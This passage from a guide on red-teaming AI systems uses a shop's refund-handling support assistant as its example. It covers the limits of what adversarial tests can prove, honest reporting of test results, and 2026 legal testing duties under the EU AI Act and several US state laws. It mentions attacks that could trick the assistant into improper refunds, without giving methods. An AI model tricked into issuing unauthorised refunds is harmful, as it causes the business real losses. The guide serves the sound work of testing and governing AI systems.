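Microsoft works with specialists in psychology and medicine and supports university labs, but a company that picks its outside experts and writes the final guidelines still decides what counts as harm. The shop could pay a few customers to help define what counts as a callous reply, and invite them to design reviews while developers can still change the plan cheaply. This would give customers earlier influence, though the head of customer support could still overrule them.

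A programme that answers only to its own company therefore can't fully meet this objection. Meeting it fully requires an outside body with power over the company, such as a regulator or a court.

### What a test can prove

One improper refund proves that the assistant can issue them, at least in that version and under those conditions, but testers can't rule out improper refunds however many attacks fail. They can use repeated failures to put an upper limit on how often a known attack works. They can't calculate a limit for attacks nobody has thought of, because they can't draw a random sample of everything a fraudster might try.

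Narrower claims can come closer to proof. Testing the purchase date check can show with near certainty that this version of the payment service refuses late refunds, but it doesn't cover fraud within the 30 days.

These limits should shape what the shop tells people outside the team. The examples in the table are invented.

| Reader | A statement that tests can support | A statement that they can't |
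|---|---|---|
| Board | "We have tested two of our three AI systems in their current versions. One serious weakness remains open, and it could cost us up to $3,000 a day." | "Our AI is secure." |
| Customers | "Outside testers attacked our assistant in November 2026, and we have repaired the serious weaknesses listed in this summary." | "Nobody can trick our assistant." |
| Auditors | "These are the systems, versions and routes we tested, the ones we left out, and the risks that managers accepted." | "The assistant passed its red team test." |

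Directors most need to know which systems and attacks the team didn't test. Customers also deserve to know when the tests took place.

Auditors check whether an organisation meets stated requirements, while testers look for failures that no requirement covers. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning by Wood and Duggan that people who treat red teaming as an audit may share less about possible vulnerabilities. An auditor can reasonably ask for the charter, the retest results and the signed risk acceptances, but marking developers down for each finding would give them a reason to keep testers away.

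### Legal duties on frontier developers

As of December 2026, the clearest legal duties to test AI apply to companies that develop the most powerful models. Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. A model poses systemic risk if its high-impact capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

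California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, because the large developers will operate in all three states. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. Hired testers would benefit from similar protection.

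Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets the audits as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works. However, auditors will check whether a developer follows a safety framework it wrote itself, so a favourable audit might only confirm that the developer kept modest promises. The framework must describe how outsiders help assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Auditors would therefore have no reason to examine how a shop's AI system handles refunds.

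### Legal duties on other organisations

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, so older guides give the wrong dates for them. The table combines the new dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with the duties that matter for testing.

| Organisation | Duty | Applies from |
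|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system that could foreseeably generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | Have adequate safeguards against it | 2 December 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system for a listed use, such as recruitment or credit scoring | Test it before release | 2 December 2027 |
| Provider of high-risk AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device or a toy | Test it before release | 2 August 2028 |
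| Deployer of a high-risk system | Oversee and monitor it, keep logs, report serious incidents | The same date as for the system's provider |

Legal 500 warns companies not to count on a further delay, because the new dates no longer depend on when technical standards appear. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

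Under the Act, a provider is roughly the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, while a deployer uses one in its work. In the European Commission's online text, *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. Attack success rates fit that description well. *Article 15* requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Neither article mentions red teaming, but a provider would struggle to show this resistance without attacking the system.

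Deployers have lighter duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, and usually keep logs for at least six months. They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. The article does not require them to attack the system.

The shop's support assistant handles refunds, which are not among the high-risk uses. If the shop bought a tool to screen job applicants, it would be a deployer, but if it built one on an outside company's model, it would probably be the provider and have to test it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also lists regular testing of security measures among the steps that companies holding personal data should take where appropriate. A shop with European customers may therefore have a duty to test even though its assistant isn't high-risk.

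The rule on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Under the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" such output. Providers therefore need evidence of how often their safeguards fail. Producing child abuse material could be a crime even in testing, so providers should get legal advice first and test their filters with lawful substitutes where possible.

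In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 law on high-risk AI systems with a narrower one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law concentrates on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when automated tools influence important decisions about them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that the legislature removed many of the original safety and testing requirements.

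The Texas Legislature's AI law, *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection*, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers both developers and deployers. *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted* explains that a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red teaming. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* lists substantial compliance with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as another defence. To use its testing as a defence, a company would need dated records of what its testers found.
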